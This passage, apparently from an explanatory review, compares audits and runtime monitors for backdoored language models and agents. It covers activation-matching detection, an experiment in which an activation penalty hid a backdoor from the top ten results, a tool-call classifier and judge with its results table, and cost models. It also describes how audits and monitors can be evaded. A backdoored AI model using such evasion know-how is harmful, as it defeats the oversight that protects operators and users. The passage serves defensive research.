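It did much worse on political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, where no relevant group reached the top ten. A random string or a password has no related subjects to test, so the method can't lead an auditor to that kind of trigger. The researchers also wrote a few of the prompt groups with the triggers in mind, which may have made the task easier. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

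The paper's evidence is less reassuring than its conclusion that an attacker couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. That version's backdoor worked 48% of the time, which could be enough for an attack that needs to succeed only once. It also misfired on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have activated it, which might have exposed it in other tests.

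Microsoft has built a scanner that also doesn't require knowledge of the trigger. It tries to make a model repeat poisoned training examples, then looks for triggers in the text. The method depends on the model having memorised those examples, and the activation-matching researchers found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

### Monitoring tool calls in the same study

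Pallakonda and colleagues also built a runtime monitor, so auditing and monitoring can be compared on the same backdoor. The monitor reads an agent's commands instead of its activations. A classifier with 66 million parameters rates each command as safe, a warning or critical. If the rating is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command.

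They tested it on 3,181 malicious commands and 6,826 legitimate ones:

| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Judge with 2 billion parameters, critical ratings only | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| The same judge, warnings as well | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| GPT-5 nano as the judge, critical ratings only | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
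| Judge with 0.8 billion parameters, critical ratings only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

All 3,181 malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations. That command was not in the classifier's training data, but the 100% doesn't show how many other attacks the classifier would catch. The smallest judge missed two uploads in conversations where the user was asking about cloud storage credentials, because an upload seemed to fit the task.

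The average would probably be lower than 520 milliseconds in normal use. The classifier sent 43% of the test commands to the judge, mainly because nearly a third were malicious. If almost all commands were legitimate, it would send about 16%, and the average would be about 200 milliseconds.

False alarms would be the bigger problem. If false alarms were independent, a monitor that flags 1.73% of legitimate commands would interrupt about 29% of harmless tasks that each take 20 commands.

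### When an audit costs less than a monitor

An audit has a fixed cost for each version of a model, while a monitor adds a small cost to every request. If an audit costs $A$, the monitor's computing costs $c$ per request, its false-positive rate is $f$ and each false alarm costs $F$, the two cost the same after

$$N = \frac{A}{c+fF}$$

requests. Here is an example with the following assumptions:

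- The audit takes 8 hours on a GPU at $2 an hour and 10 hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, for a total of $1,016. Eight GPU-hours is roughly the most that training two poisoned models and their two benign twins took in the SilentCall study.
- Each request costs $0.001 to serve and includes one command.
- An activation probe adds 5% to the serving cost and has a false-positive rate of 0.01%.
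- The command monitor uses 0.2 seconds of GPU time per request and has a false-positive rate of 1.73%.
- A false alarm costs $0.42, as in the earlier customer-service example.

| | Computing per request | False alarms per request | Requests before the monitor costs more than one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | $0.00005 | $0.00004 | 11 million |
| Command monitor | $0.00011 | $0.0073 | 140,000 |

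At a million requests a day, running the probe would cost more than the audit after 11 days, and running the command monitor would do so after about three hours. False alarms account for 98% of the command monitor's cost, so a more accurate judge could save money even if it used several times as much computing.

Whether audits or the probe would cost less also depends on how often the developer updates the model. With a new version every week, audits would cost $1,016 a week and the probe about $640. With a new version every month, the probe would cost more than twice as much as the audit. For a company with only 1,000 requests a day, one audit would cost as much as 30 years of running the probe. But if a hub audited the model once for 5,000 such companies, each company's share would be about 20 cents.

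This comparison covers cost but not how much protection each method gives. It also assumes a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which is optimistic for a probe that has to catch an unfamiliar backdoor.

### Why one audit is not enough

An audit covers only the version checked, so it wouldn't find a backdoor added to a compressed copy of the model. Publishers often release such copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on ordinary computers. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that many people run these copies, and that whoever makes one could add a backdoor.

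There are many model versions to check. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. If none of those 9,000 had Lazarus edits, a detector with a false-positive rate of 9.7% would still flag about 870 of them. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) used a backdoor to demonstrate that identical weights can behave differently on different hardware. An auditor should therefore test a model on the kind of machine that will run it.

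A monitor keeps working after each model update, although the operator may have to recalibrate it. But it checks only the requests that arrive, whereas an auditor may find signs of a trigger that nobody has used yet.

### Using an audit and a monitor together

Suppose an audit finds 70% of backdoors and a monitor catches 60% when they are triggered. If their failures are independent, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If they tend to fail on the same backdoors, they could miss as many as 30%, in which case the monitor would add nothing. This could happen if both rely on activations and the attacker has trained the model to keep its activations normal. A monitor is therefore most useful when it relies on different evidence from the audit.

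Results from pre-release checks can also improve monitoring, and vice versa. If activation matching points to a subject but not an exact trigger, an operator could require approval for risky actions in conversations about that subject. When a monitor catches a triggered request, an auditor can try that request on other versions of the model, and the developer can use it to test a repair.

### Actions or activations

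Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands because the attack has to end in a command, whatever the trigger. This works even if the activations look normal, and it doesn't require the weights. A customer who uses an agent through a company's online interface can therefore do it if their own software carries out the commands. In the SilentCall study, the agents' replies would have revealed almost nothing about the attack, but their commands showed it plainly.

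Reading activations may add little against such attacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detected hidden side tasks only slightly better than the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Pallakonda and colleagues did not run an activation monitor on live requests, so their study doesn't show which method works better on their backdoor.

Monitoring actions is less useful when a harmful action looks normal, such as adding a small security flaw to a long program. A judge that reads the conversation may miss such an action if it fits the user's request. An activation monitor could in principle detect that a trigger caused the action, but the detectors tested so far often fail on unfamiliar backdoors.

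Image classifiers leave even less to inspect, because a wrong label looks just like a right one. But for an agent with access to files and credentials, it is more practical to start by checking commands before they run. An operator with access to the weights can add an activation probe later.
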